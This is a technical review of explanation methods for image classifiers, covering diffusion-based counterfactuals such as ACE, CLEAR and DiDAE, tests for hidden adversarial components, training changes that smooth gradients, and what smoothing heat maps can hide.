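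Jeanneret and colleagues tested ACE on the celebrity portraits in CelebA and CelebA-HQ, where the classifier predicted smiling or age, and on traffic scenes labelled "forward" or "slow down". For smiles in CelebA, ACE had an FID of 1.27, compared with 3.17 for their earlier method DiME, which steers the diffusion model itself towards the target class. FID makes the counterfactuals look more realistic than they are, because most of their pixels come straight from the original photographs. The team therefore also calculated a stricter score, sFID, by comparing counterfactuals made from half of the photographs with the untouched other half. The gap then narrowed to 3.97 for ACE against 4.89 for DiME.

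ACE did much worse on ImageNet. For edits between zebras and sorrel horses, only 47% of the images flipped the ResNet-50's prediction when $d$ was the sum of absolute differences, and 81% when it was based on squared differences. Jeanneret and colleagues suggest that the classifier relies on many factors for these images, including the background. The portrait results may also depend on the settings. Jeanneret and colleagues report that at least 95% of their portrait counterfactuals succeed, but when *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* ran ACE on age in CelebA-HQ, only 63% did.

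An ablation on smiles in CelebA gives an idea of how much the flips depend on the particular filter.

| Image | Flip rate | FID | sFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-explanation | 99.8% | 1.87 | 4.63 |
| Pre-explanation, denoised in finer steps | 93.4% | 2.64 | 4.61 |
| Final ACE image | 99.9% | 1.27 | 3.97 |

To save computing time, the search uses a coarse version of the diffusion process with few steps. Denoising the same images in finer steps, which the search had not used, undid about 6% of the flips, while 93% survived. Some of the changes were apparently tuned to the coarse version, much as an ordinary adversarial example is tuned to a network.

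### Counterfactuals without a generative model

Elliott and colleagues tried a lighter remedy. They suspected that adversarial changes work by growing from layer to layer. If each of 16 layers doubles a small change, it ends up about 65,000 times as large. They therefore penalise changes in the network's internal activations as well as in the pixels:

$$\min_{x'}\;(M(x')-T)^2+\lambda'\sum_l\lVert h_l(x')-h_l(x)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2$$

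$M$ is the margin of the original class over the highest-scoring other class, $T$ is a negative target for that margin, and $h_l$ are the activations of layer $l$. The middle term is a perceptual distance that heavily penalises changes that are tiny in the pixels but large in these activations.

The resulting changes concentrated on the object but were still too small to see, so Elliott and colleagues show them as heat maps. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, boxes drawn around the strongest changes missed the object 43% of the time, compared with 48% for Grad-CAM. Without the perceptual penalty, the changes were ordinary adversarial ones and the boxes missed slightly more often, 46% of the time, so even ordinary adversarial changes carry some information about where the object is. However, viewers can't tell from a heat map what would have to change.

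*Feature Accentuation* uses a similar penalty and gets visible changes. It starts from the Fourier coefficients of a real photograph $x_0$ and solves

$$\max_z\;\mathbb E_\tau\Big[a(\tau(\mathcal F^{-1}(z)))-\lambda\,\lVert h_l(\tau(\mathcal F^{-1}(z)))-h_l(\tau(x_0))\rVert\Big]$$

where $a$ is the response of the chosen feature and $\tau$ is a random crop with added noise. Each step averages over 16 such crops, and the original always gets the same crop as the altered image. The most important difference from the perceptual ball is probably the goal. Elliott and colleagues look for the smallest change that flips the label, which favours invisible changes, whereas Feature Accentuation strengthens the feature as far as the penalty allows.

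The layer in which the distance is measured strongly affects the result. A distance in pixel space allowed only faint patterns spread over the whole image, while a distance in a very deep layer let new objects appear everywhere. Early layers worked best because their edge detectors respond strongly to faint, fine patterns, so the distance penalises those patterns heavily.

The method uses no generator, so these images cannot pick up a generator's version of a beak or a wheel. But the method can still add features absent from the photograph. When the researchers strengthened "school bus" in a picture of an iguana, parts of a bus appeared, although the iguana had suppressed that class. They therefore fade out the changes wherever an attribution map shows no trace of the feature in the original.

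The paper argues that the images are not adversarial because their activations correlate with those of natural images of the class across the layers of the network. The correlation was higher than between pairs of natural images. But this is partly due to the penalty, which keeps the activations close to those of a real photograph. The paper also tested whether people could predict which of two images would activate a feature more. They were right 50.3% of the time without help, 55.9% with strongly activating photographs and 58.4% with accentuated images. The paper reports a significant advantage (p = 0.021), which is hard to reconcile with standard errors of about 5 percentage points.

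### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Most recent methods keep the diffusion model and try to make it faster and more selective about where it edits. *MaskDiME* (2026) recomputes the editable region from the classifier's gradients as the image develops. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) holds the noise at one level and refines the same noisy image repeatedly. It adds perceptual and total-variation penalties and stops once the target class is probable enough. FiRe takes 6.4 minutes for 1,000 small portraits, about a third of MaskDiME's time.

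Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, work on a compressed version of the image and look at the direction of the classifier's gradient. At each step, the generative model proposes a direction $v$ towards a natural image, and the classifier proposes a direction $u$ towards the target class. If the two conflict, CLEAR splits $u$ into a part that opposes $v$ and a part at right angles to it, and weakens only the opposing part:

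$$\hat u=u_\perp+(1-\beta)\,u_\parallel,\qquad \beta=\min\big(1,\,-2\cos(u,v)\big)$$

If $u$ points 100 degrees away from $v$, the opposing part shrinks by about 35%, and from 120 degrees it drops to zero. For smiles in CelebA-HQ, keeping the whole opposing part raised the FID from 2.18 to 4.47, while always removing it lowered the flip rate from 99.6% to 95.6%. Finally, CLEAR restores the original pixels outside the editable region.

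The table gives the results that CLEAR reports. RCSB, from 2025, confines the edit to a chosen region.

| Method | Smile: FID | Smile: flip rate | Zebra and sorrel: FID | Zebra and sorrel: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE (absolute differences) | 3.2 | 95.0% | 84.5 | 47.0% |
| RCSB | 3.0 | 98.9% | 8.0 | 94.7% |
| MaskDiME | 2.5 | 99.4% | 32.5 | 99.7% |
| CLEAR | 2.2 | 99.6% | 24.3 | 99.9% |

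ACE's 95.0% is probably the minimum guaranteed in its paper rather than a measurement, since the same figure appears for both attributes and both versions of the method. Results on ImageNet have improved the most since 2023, although these tests cover only three pairs of similar animals. RCSB still has the best FID on all three pairs, and CLEAR is about 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME.

None of these scores can rule out adversarial examples. A change too small to see would flip nearly every prediction, leave the FID almost perfect and preserve the person's identity. Another common score counts how many facial attributes change according to a separate network, and lower is better. For ageing, one method in the comparison, ECED, averages 0.84. If the count includes age itself, the network detected no change in at least 16% of the images, but this doesn't follow if the score counts only the other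 attributes, as Zeng and colleagues describe it. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes the COUT score as rewarding sparse changes that flip the prediction. COUT rose from 0.65 to 0.71 when CLEAR kept the whole conflicting gradient, even though the images got worse.

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* argues that a diffusion model alone can't prevent adversarial counterfactuals, because a classifier's score also has small, unrepresentative bumps among natural-looking images, and a realistic portrait could flip the label because of one of them. Its method, SCE, therefore trains a smoother copy of the classifier and follows the copy's gradient, but stops only when the original classifier's prediction changes. The paper adds that a crude counterfactual is more useful than a beautiful one if only the crude one correctly exposes a flaw.

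Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, drop gradients from the search altogether. Their method, DiDAE, represents a photograph by the output $z$ of a frozen vision model, moves it along one direction $v_k$ from a dictionary of concepts, and turns the result back into an image:

$$z'=z+\delta_k v_k$$

The method then checks whether the new image changes the real classifier's answer. Because it uses no pixel-by-pixel ascent, a faint pattern can't build up over many steps. It is also up to 2,000 times as fast as its gradient-based competitors. On a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, it found that a view down a receding railway track could change the answer. But it can only find features that are in the dictionary and that the decoder can draw, so it would miss a classifier's reliance on an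 invisible texture.

### Testing for a hidden adversarial component

A simple first test is to subtract the original photograph from the counterfactual, split the difference $\delta$ into a smooth part and a fine part with a low-pass filter, and add each part to the original separately. If the fine part flips the prediction while the photograph looks unchanged, the counterfactual contains an adversarial example. If neither part flips it alone, the visible edit may depend on fine changes that people can't see. The test can mislead because some fine detail is meaningful, such as a zebra's stripes, and because smooth adversarial changes would pass through the filter.

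One check that doesn't depend on frequency is to show the counterfactual to a second network. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (2021) defines the oracle score as the share of images that both the explained classifier and a separately trained one, the oracle, assign to the target class. In its experiments, realistic counterfactuals scored better than tiny adversarial-like changes. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) uses the same name for the share of images on which the two networks agree, whichever class they choose. An explainer that returned every photograph unchanged would score very well on this version, since two accurate networks mostly agree about ordinary photographs. It would score poorly on the same paper's oracle target accuracy, which is the share of images that the oracle places in the target class.

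The oracle can accept an adversarial image or reject an accurate counterfactual. Adversarial changes often transfer between networks, especially those that downsample in the same way, so an oracle works better if its architecture differs from the classifier's. An accurate counterfactual will fail the test if the classifier relies on a shortcut that the oracle never learned. Disagreement between the two networks is therefore a reason to look at the image more closely, but it doesn't prove that the image is adversarial.

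Logits can also reveal an adversarial example. In *Counterfactual Explanation Based on Gradual Construction for Deep Networks*, Jung, Kang and colleagues (2020) collected 100 failed counterfactuals of handwritten digits that a network classified as "0". Their logits for the other nine digits were generally higher than those of real zeros. The researchers then made their method match the average logits of real examples, which gave clearer digits. However, logits are no longer an independent check once a method optimises for them, and ten logits only loosely constrain an image of 784 pixels.

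Fong and Vedaldi also used masks to detect adversarial examples. The masks they learned for adversarial photographs looked abnormal, and a classifier trained on masks distinguished adversarial from clean photographs with 93.6% accuracy. Blurring the masked region restored the network's original prediction for 41% of 5,000 adversarial photographs. They tested only one kind of attack, on photographs with no visible edit that could conceal it.

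The most convincing check is to make the change in the real world. ACE's counterfactuals suggested that the portrait classifier associated frowning with age and high cheekbones with smiling. Jeanneret and colleagues photographed someone without a frown and then with one, and the prediction changed from young to old. The classifier also labelled a person with high cheekbones as smiling when they weren't, and red make-up on the cheeks made it more confident. These are single cases, but no optimiser had altered the new photographs.

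## Can the network be changed so that its gradients are smoother?

Most of the remedies so far do not change the network's weights. Another option is to build or train the network differently, so that its gradient is smoother before any filtering. The gradient then describes the new network's local behaviour exactly, but not necessarily the original network's. A hospital choosing between X-ray classifiers can pick the one with clearer heat maps, but an auditor who has to explain an existing system's decision can't substitute a retrained network, because it may have reached the same answer for other reasons.

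### Rounding off the ReLU

The simplest change is to the activation function. Mehrpanah and colleagues, whose theorem links sharp bends in a network to grain in its heat maps, replaced every ReLU with SoftPlus:

$$\mathrm{SoftPlus}(x;\beta)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(1+e^{\beta x}\big)$$

SoftPlus is close to a ReLU blurred with a Gaussian. A larger $\beta$ makes its bend sharper and brings the curve closer to an ordinary ReLU. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at $x=0$, whereas the slope of SoftPlus, $1/(1+e^{-\beta x})$, rises gradually. At $\beta=0.9$, it rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over nearly 5 units of input. In the backward pass, each unit multiplies the gradient by its slope, so a small change to the photograph adjusts these factors slightly instead of switching them on or off.

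The table gives the expected frequency of several kinds of heat map for small convolutional networks trained on Imagenette, in the paper's scaled units.

| Heat map | ReLU network | SoftPlus network, $\beta=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.390 | 0.202 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.196 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.202 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.177 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.205 |

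The raw gradient of the SoftPlus network has a lower expected frequency than any of the ReLU network's maps, so SmoothGrad has little high-frequency content to remove from it.

Smoother networks usually learn more slowly than ReLU networks, partly because the standard ways of setting the initial weights suit ReLU. Mehrpanah and colleagues therefore stopped every network at the same validation accuracy, which was only 60% for Imagenette. This makes the comparison fair, but the drop from 0.390 to 0.202 comes from networks that were not fully trained. When they removed the cap and trained for about 200 passes through the data, the smoother networks ended up less accurate. The sharper networks still had more high-frequency content in their gradients, but the trend was less clear. They attribute the lower accuracy to fine detail that the smoother networks can't learn, though poorly chosen initial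 weights could also explain some of it.

Vision transformers gain little from this remedy, since most of them already use the smooth GELU.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training keeps the architecture and changes the training examples. For each photograph $x$ with label $y$, the program looks for the most damaging small change $\delta$, then adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the network classifies the damaged version correctly:

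$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

Here $L$ is the classification loss and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. On ImageNet, $\varepsilon$ is usually 4/255, or four grey levels.

A simple example shows why this should produce recognisable gradients. Suppose a checkerboard one grey level strong marks one class and the inverted checkerboard marks another. An attacker who can move each pixel by four levels can turn +1 into −3, so the pattern is useless to a network that must withstand the attack. An edge with a contrast of 128 levels keeps at least 120 of them, so the network can still rely on it. A pattern's usefulness under attack depends on its strength rather than its fineness. A faint, smooth tint would be as useless as the checkerboard, while a zebra's stripes would stay useful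 however narrow they were.

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) credits Tsipras and colleagues (2019) with observing that the gradients of robust classifiers align well with human perception. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found the same in networks trained adversarially on faces, whose gradients traced the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face. That paper also cites evidence that networks become more vulnerable to inversion, a privacy attack that reconstructs faces resembling those in the training data, when their gradients follow the directions in which real images vary.

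Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured the resemblance by correlating the logarithm of the edge strength at each pixel with the logarithm of the heat map, using 10,000 photographs. The table compares four ways of training the same kind of vision transformer, a Swin-B. Accuracy under attack was measured with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, at four grey levels.

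| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correlation with edges | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | −0.45 | 0.75 |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 56.1% | +0.56 | 2.94 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 51.6% | +0.56 | 1.85 |
| Edge alignment | 76.8% | 35.0% | +0.61 | – |

The ordinary network's gradient is stronger in flat areas than along edges, and adversarial training reverses this. However, it lowers accuracy by 7 percentage points and takes almost four times as much computing time per batch. The loss of accuracy was larger for an older network, ResNet-50. Among publicly available models, an adversarially trained version scored 64.0%, compared with 76.4% for an ordinary one.

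These correlations show that the fine detail remaining in the gradient is mostly where the photograph also has detail. They don't establish that the gradient has fewer high frequencies, because edges themselves contain many of them.

The gradient penalty in the table follows from the weighted-sum argument. For small changes,

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_xL\rVert_1$$

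so adversarial training acts roughly like a charge on the summed size of the gradient's entries. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied that charge directly, using only ordinary photographs, and got most of the robustness for about 60% of the computing time. This may help explain why a similar penalty made the synthesised images of Srinivas and Fleuret easier to recognise.

The penalty works only with smooth activations. To reduce it, training has to differentiate the gradient itself, but a ReLU's slope is constant on either side of its corner, so this derivative doesn't reflect that a small change in the weights could switch a unit on or off. A ResNet-50 with ReLUs trained this way reached a standard accuracy of 16.9%, compared with 60.3% for a version with GELU. With adversarial training, both versions reached about 59%. Changing the activations in a trained network requires some retraining.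 When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a trained ResNet-50, its accuracy fell to 0% until they briefly retrained it.

For the last row of the table, they trained the network to make its class gradients resemble an edge map of the photograph, without limiting their size. This alone produced considerable robustness, which they take as evidence that recognisable gradients help cause robustness instead of merely accompanying it. Such gradients are somewhat suspect as explanations, though, because the training pushes them to follow edges whether or not those edges decide the label. Their resemblance to the photograph is therefore no longer evidence that the network relies on sensible features.

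*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* argues that robust classifiers resist the arbitrary gradient manipulation that Srinivas and Fleuret described, because the attacks used in training depend on the gradients. This can't hold for the gradient of a single logit, because shifting all the logits equally changes neither the loss nor the attacks.

### Do robust networks see as people do?

Synthesised images are a harder test of robust networks, because gradient ascent soon moves much farther than the four grey levels that the training covers. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested such images on macaques in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*. They recorded from face-selective areas of the visual cortex and fitted a weighted sum of a network's activations to the responses at each recording site. An ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially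 trained one predicted the responses to new photographs about equally well.

Prince and colleagues then used the Feature Accentuation method to alter ten photographs in small steps, each meant to raise or lower the response by a set amount, and showed the results to the monkey the next day. Averaged over the five most reliable sites, the correlation between intended and actual responses was 0.855 for the robust network and 0.470 for the ordinary one. In a second monkey, the correlations were 0.711 and 0.308, respectively. The robust network's images emphasised the contours of faces, while the ordinary network's changed local textures such as hair and fur. According to a conference abstract, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025), adversarially trained vision transformers also worked well for controlling the neurons.

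This is unusually good evidence that the changes in an image are not just quirks of one network, since a brain has neither the network's weights nor its downsampling grid. But the evidence comes from a handful of recording sites in face areas, and the images came from fitted sums of activations, not from class scores.

Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, report that the models that fail at this task tend to make high-frequency changes, and they trace the failure to the fitted weights. Suppose a coarse pattern varies across photographs with a variance of 1, and a fine one with a variance of 0.01. A weight error of $\Delta$ adds $\Delta^2$ to the squared prediction error for the coarse pattern but only $0.01\,\Delta^2$ for the fine one. The weight on the fine pattern can therefore be wrong by ten times as much for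 the same increase in prediction error. Image synthesis moves along the weights, so it reproduces that error at full size. The theory covers linear regression on a network's features. If something similar happens when a classifier learns its own weights, that would be another source of fine patterns, separate from strides and sharp bends.

Recognisable gradients don't guarantee that a network sorts objects as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that pairs of strong robust classifiers labelled differently, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time, while the majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time.

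The study's design nearly guarantees the figure of one half, so it counts less against the classifiers than it seems to. The two classifiers disagree on every picture, so any answer a person gives must match exactly one of them. A fairer comparison used 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues conclude that robustness and human alignment are separate properties.

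### Gentler downsampling

Anti-aliased downsampling can remove the grid from strided layers with much less retraining. If a layer keeps every second value in a row and every output has a gradient of 1, the inputs get gradients of 1, 0, 1, 0. Anti-aliased downsampling first replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its two neighbours, using the weights ¼, ½ and ¼. A kept position then receives ½ from its own output, and a skipped position receives ¼ from the output on either side, so every input gets the same gradient of ½.

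When the outputs' gradients vary, the cancellation is only approximate. A slow wave of 0.05 cycles per pixel in the gradient normally produces an equally strong copy at 0.45 cycles per pixel. This filter reduces the copy to about 2.5% of that strength. The filter also acts in the forward pass, where it halves the amplitude of a wave four pixels long, so the network loses some real detail.

Arya and colleagues removed the grids from their chest X-ray heat maps this way, and average-pooling has a similar effect. The loss of accuracy seems to depend mainly on how carefully the network is adapted to the change. Herdt and colleagues found a large loss with plain averaging in the forward pass, but a negligible one with replacement layers trained to imitate the originals.

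### Penalising high frequencies during training

The training objective can also include the spectrum of the heat map. Tseng, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2020), in *Fourier-transform-based attribution priors improve the interpretability and stability of deep learning models*, did this for networks that take DNA sequences as input. The networks predict where certain proteins that control genes bind to DNA. These proteins bind to short patterns called motifs, about 6 to 20 letters long, which biologists find using attribution scores for each letter. In ordinary networks these scores are noisy and change with the random starting weights.

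Their loss is $L_c+\lambda L_p$, where $L_c$ is the ordinary prediction loss and $L_p$ penalises high frequencies in the input gradient along the sequence:

$$L_p=1-\sum_i w_i\,\hat m_i,\qquad w_i=\begin{cases}1 & i\le T\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{1+(i-T)^{s}} & i>T\end{cases}$$

The $\hat m_i$ are the Fourier magnitudes, scaled to add up to 1. The cut-off $T$ corresponds to the shortest plausible motif, 6 or 7 letters, and $s$ is 0.2. An attribution curve with nothing above the cut-off has a penalty of 0. If all its magnitude is one step above the cut-off, the penalty is 0.5, and if it is all a hundred steps above, the penalty is about 0.72. Because of the scaling, shrinking the gradient alone doesn't lower the penalty.

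Tseng and colleagues tested the penalty on four datasets. For networks that give a yes-or-no answer, the best test accuracy out of 30 random starts rose by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points. The attributions of networks with different starting weights became 6% to 63% more similar. The most convincing result comes from artificial sequences with planted motifs, where the right answer was known. The share of importance that fell on the motifs rose from 22% to 66%. The researchers measured this with DeepSHAP, an attribution method different from the gradient they had penalised, so the networks had not just learned to produce a smooth gradient.

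The penalty also changes which features the network uses. In another artificial dataset, the letters G and C were slightly more common in sequences where the protein binds, so their frequency helped predict binding. A network that uses this frequency gives G and C scores of one sign and A and T scores of the other, so the scores alternate rapidly along the sequence. The penalised networks relied on it less. This suits a biologist looking for motifs, but the attributions are smoother partly because the penalty discourages the use of a predictive feature.

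A simpler penalty on differences between neighbouring scores, similar to total variation, worked less well. It penalises the changes in score at the start and end of every motif, so it pushes the network to find fewer motifs. The Fourier penalty allows any number of motifs, provided they are wide enough. Tseng and colleagues suspect that their method would also help with images. The cut-off would be harder to choose for images, because a photograph has no equivalent of a shortest motif, and a wire or a whisker can be one pixel wide.

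### Weight decay

Many networks are already trained with a mild penalty of a related kind, weight decay (also called L2 regularisation), which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. *Frequency Regularization* (Lu, 2025) compared ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with and without it, using the Fourier transform of their 3 by 3 filters. During training, the high-frequency energy in the filters grew to about 5.5 times its initial value without weight decay, but only 2.4 times with it. Weight decay also raised test accuracy from 92.0% to 94.5%. It made the network better at handling blurred and low-resolution images but worse at handling random noise.

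Lu describes weight decay as a low-pass filter, but this measure can't distinguish filtering from uniform shrinking because it compares high-frequency energy only with its own starting value, not with the low frequencies. Filters with the same shape and weights about a third smaller would get the same score. Better evidence for selective filtering comes from Lu's small test network, which learned a sum of three waves. Moderate weight decay worsened its fit to the slowest wave by only 3%, but to the other two by 43% and 34%. However, those waves describe how the output varies with a single input number, and have nothing to do with spatial detail.

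Lu did not examine any heat maps, and small weights evidently don't ensure clean attributions. In the DNA experiments, weight decay improved predictions even more than the Fourier penalty but made the attributions worse than using no penalty. The overlap between important letters and the measured binding regions was 0.595 without a penalty, 0.585 with weight decay and 0.616 with the Fourier penalty.

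### Retraining part of a vision transformer

In *Spec2R*, Wróbel, Tabor and colleagues (2026) searched vision transformers for the layers that add high frequencies. Each transformer block has attention, which mixes information between patches, and a small network called an MLP, which processes each patch separately. They reduced the patch representations after each block to their three main components, arranged these as small images and measured their average spatial frequency.

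In DINO, a network trained without labels, the average frequency fell through the early blocks and then stayed level or declined. In three networks trained with labels, it rose because of the MLPs in the middle blocks. This makes sense because an MLP processes each patch separately, which can exaggerate small differences between neighbours, while mixing patches tends to even them out.

Their method, Spec²R, fine-tunes only the MLPs and the final classification layer. It penalises any rise in average frequency from one block to the next:

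$$\mathcal L_r=\frac13\sum_{i}\sum_{b=1}^{3}\big[\mu^{(i)}_b-\mu^{(i-1)}_b\big]_+$$

where $\mu^{(i)}_b$ is the average frequency of component $b$ after block $i$, and the brackets count only increases. Another term keeps the mix of directions in the spectrum stable, and a third keeps the output probabilities close to those of the original network. Training takes about 1,300 steps of 64 images, or some 83,000 images, which is less than a tenth of one pass through ImageNet.

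In the last block of DeiT-III, one of the three supervised networks, the best attention head's share of attention inside the box around the object rose from 66% to 86%, compared with 79% for DINO's best head. Accuracy fell by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points across the three networks. Resistance to very weak attacks improved, with DeiT-III's accuracy rising from 17.8% to 41.5% under changes of 0.3 grey levels. At one grey level its accuracy was still only 1.8%, so this is no substitute for adversarial training.

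Wróbel and colleagues measured patch representations and attention maps, not input gradients. Patches are 16 pixels wide, so the finest pattern in their spectra, one that alternates from patch to patch, has a wavelength of 32 pixels. The penalty doesn't directly restrict grain within a patch, and whether it makes the input gradient smoother is untested. The fine-tuned network's attention maps also may not explain the original network, even though the two networks give nearly the same answers, because the maps depend on the internal representations that the fine-tuning changed.

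## What is lost when high frequencies are removed?

Suppose most of the horse photographs in a training set came from one agency, whose software marks its pictures by making pixel columns alternately one grey level brighter and one grey level darker. A network can learn this mark even though people can't see it. With the weights of 1 and −1 from the earlier linear example, the mark adds about 590 to the "horse" score. Suppose the visible horse adds 60.

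Multiplying the gradient by the photograph and summing the results gives each pattern's share of the score. The mark gets 91% of the credit, and the heat map looks like static. Blurring the gradient first, with a Gaussian 1 pixel wide, leaves the stripes with 0.7% of their strength, so the mark's credit drops from 590 to about 4, while the horse keeps nearly all of its 60. The cleaned map shows a horse, so anyone using it to check the classifier would conclude that the classifier recognises horses by their shape. They would miss its reliance on the mark until horses from another source scored only 60.

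A quick check is to apply the same blur to the photograph and run the network on it again. Here the score would fall from 650 to about 64, so the blur must have removed something the network depends on. A drop is harder to interpret with a real network, because blurring also weakens edges and the training data may not have included blurred photographs.

### Fine detail as evidence

Similarly, *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (2020) found that radiologists could largely do without high frequencies when judging soft tissue lesions in mammograms, whereas neural networks used them. The high frequencies the networks used were not concentrated in the areas that radiologists consider suspicious, and may have been scattered across the image. A smooth heat map centred on the lesion would therefore reassure a radiologist even though the network partly relies on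 something else. That other information could be a real sign of disease that people overlook or a trace of how the image was made, and either would be worth knowing about.

An even clearer case would be a detector of generated images that relies on the checkerboard patterns deconvolution can leave in a generator's output. The detector's heat map should show these patterns, but a filter meant to remove checkerboards from heat maps would erase them.

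Removing high frequencies can also help, depending on the size of the evidence, so it is hard to choose a cut-off in advance. In *SMSP*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) hid letters and digits in textured pictures, where people can read them by squinting, and asked AI models that take images as input to read them. For Qwen3-VL-8B, low-pass filtering the picture raised accuracy on medium-sized characters hidden in noise from 11.4% to 59.1%, but lowered it on small ones from 48.7% to 17.1%. Another method, which uses blurring, reduced accuracy on small characters on a plain white background from 97.1% to 10.0%. These experiments filtered the model's input and not an explanation, but filtering a heat map has the same problem when the evidence varies in size. Tu and colleagues gave the model several versions of each picture, filtered to different degrees. Similarly, showing heat maps at several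 cut-offs would let a viewer see what disappears from one to the next.

### The explanation gap

Mehrpanah and colleagues propose a way to measure how far an explanation departs from the model. In their account, smoothing methods return the gradient of a different, smoother function $\tilde f$. SmoothGrad, given enough noisy copies, returns the gradient of the score averaged over the noise, $\tilde f(x)=\mathbb E[f(x+\varepsilon)]$. The explanation gap is the squared distance between the two gradients, added up over the images in a dataset $\mathcal X$:

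$$\mathcal G(f,\tilde f)=\int_{x\in\mathcal X}\lVert\nabla f(x)-\nabla\tilde f(x)\rVert_2^2\,dx$$

The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, because it involves no stand-in.

The gap can be large even when the two functions are nearly the same. In the earlier example of a slow wave with a faint, fast ripple, SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.01 removes only the ripple, so the stand-in's score never differs from the model's by much more than 0.05. But the ripple accounts for 96% of the squared slope, so the gap is 25 times as large as what the explanation keeps.

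For most methods nobody can write down the stand-in, so Mehrpanah and colleagues use a proxy, the change in expected frequency between the plain gradient and the finished heat map $e_f$:

$$\Delta\mathrm{EF}=\big|\mathrm{EF}(\nabla f)-\mathrm{EF}(e_f)\big|$$

The first two columns of the table are for the small networks trained on Imagenette, and the other two are for standard ImageNet networks. The values are in the paper's scaled units.

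| Method | ReLU network | SoftPlus network | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.104 | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.097 | 0.025 | 0.130 | 0.041 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.031 | 0.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| DeepLift | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.003 |

(The paper prints Grad-CAM's expected frequency on ResNet-50 as 1.133. The plain gradient's is 0.263, so a gap of 0.130 implies 0.133, and the leading 1 is probably a misprint.)

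### Does the proxy measure unfaithfulness?

A low value doesn't guarantee a faithful map. If we mirror the plain gradient from left to right, it highlights the wrong side of the photograph, but its expected frequency doesn't change and the proxy stays at zero. Mehrpanah and colleagues count insensitivity to shifts and rotations as an advantage. It does make texture comparisons more robust, but people mainly want a heat map to show the position of the highlighted pixels.

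A high value also doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful. On ResNet-50, guided backpropagation has a higher expected frequency than the plain gradient (0.294 against 0.263), so its value of 0.031 comes from added roughness, not smoothing. A filter that removed only the grid caused by downsampling would also get a positive value, even though untrained networks have that grid too.

The deeper problem is the assumption that the plain gradient is the right reference, because which explanation is "faithful" depends on the size of the change. In the ripple example, raising a black pixel's brightness by 0.1, about 25 grey levels, raises the score by 0.59. The plain gradient predicts a rise of 3.77, and the smoothed one predicts 0.63. Raising the brightness by only 0.001, a quarter of a grey level, raises the score by 0.036. The plain gradient predicts 0.038, and the smoothed one predicts 0.006.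 The smoothed explanation is therefore far better for changes that a person could see, but far worse for the tiny changes that adversarial examples exploit.

I would therefore not read the proxy as a faithfulness score.

The metric measures how much a method changes the texture of the gradient. Mehrpanah and colleagues describe it as meaningful mainly for comparing methods and as a sign of how much engineering went into each one. It is still useful as a warning that smoothing may have removed something important. SmoothGrad changes the ReLU network's maps about twenty times as much as the SoftPlus network's, so there is much more reason to check what was removed from the ReLU network's maps.

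### Do cleaner pictures help people?

Smoothing might be worth the loss of detail if it helps people understand the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines an explanation's utility as the difference it makes to how accurately people predict the model's behaviour. Several studies have measured something close to this for synthesised images.

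In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), ten people saw two photographs and chose which one strongly activated a particular channel of GoogLeNet. As a guide, they also saw images that activated the channel strongly and others that activated it weakly. They were right 82% of the time when the guide images were synthesised by the 2017 Fourier method, and 92% of the time when they were real photographs. They also answered almost four seconds faster with the photographs. Without a guide, they were right close to 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

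In a second experiment with 23 people, photographs again did better than synthesised images, with 91% against 72%. Experts did no better than lay people. Photographs may have an unfair advantage because the test also uses photographs, but Borowski and colleagues argue that these explanations are meant to show how a network behaves on natural images.

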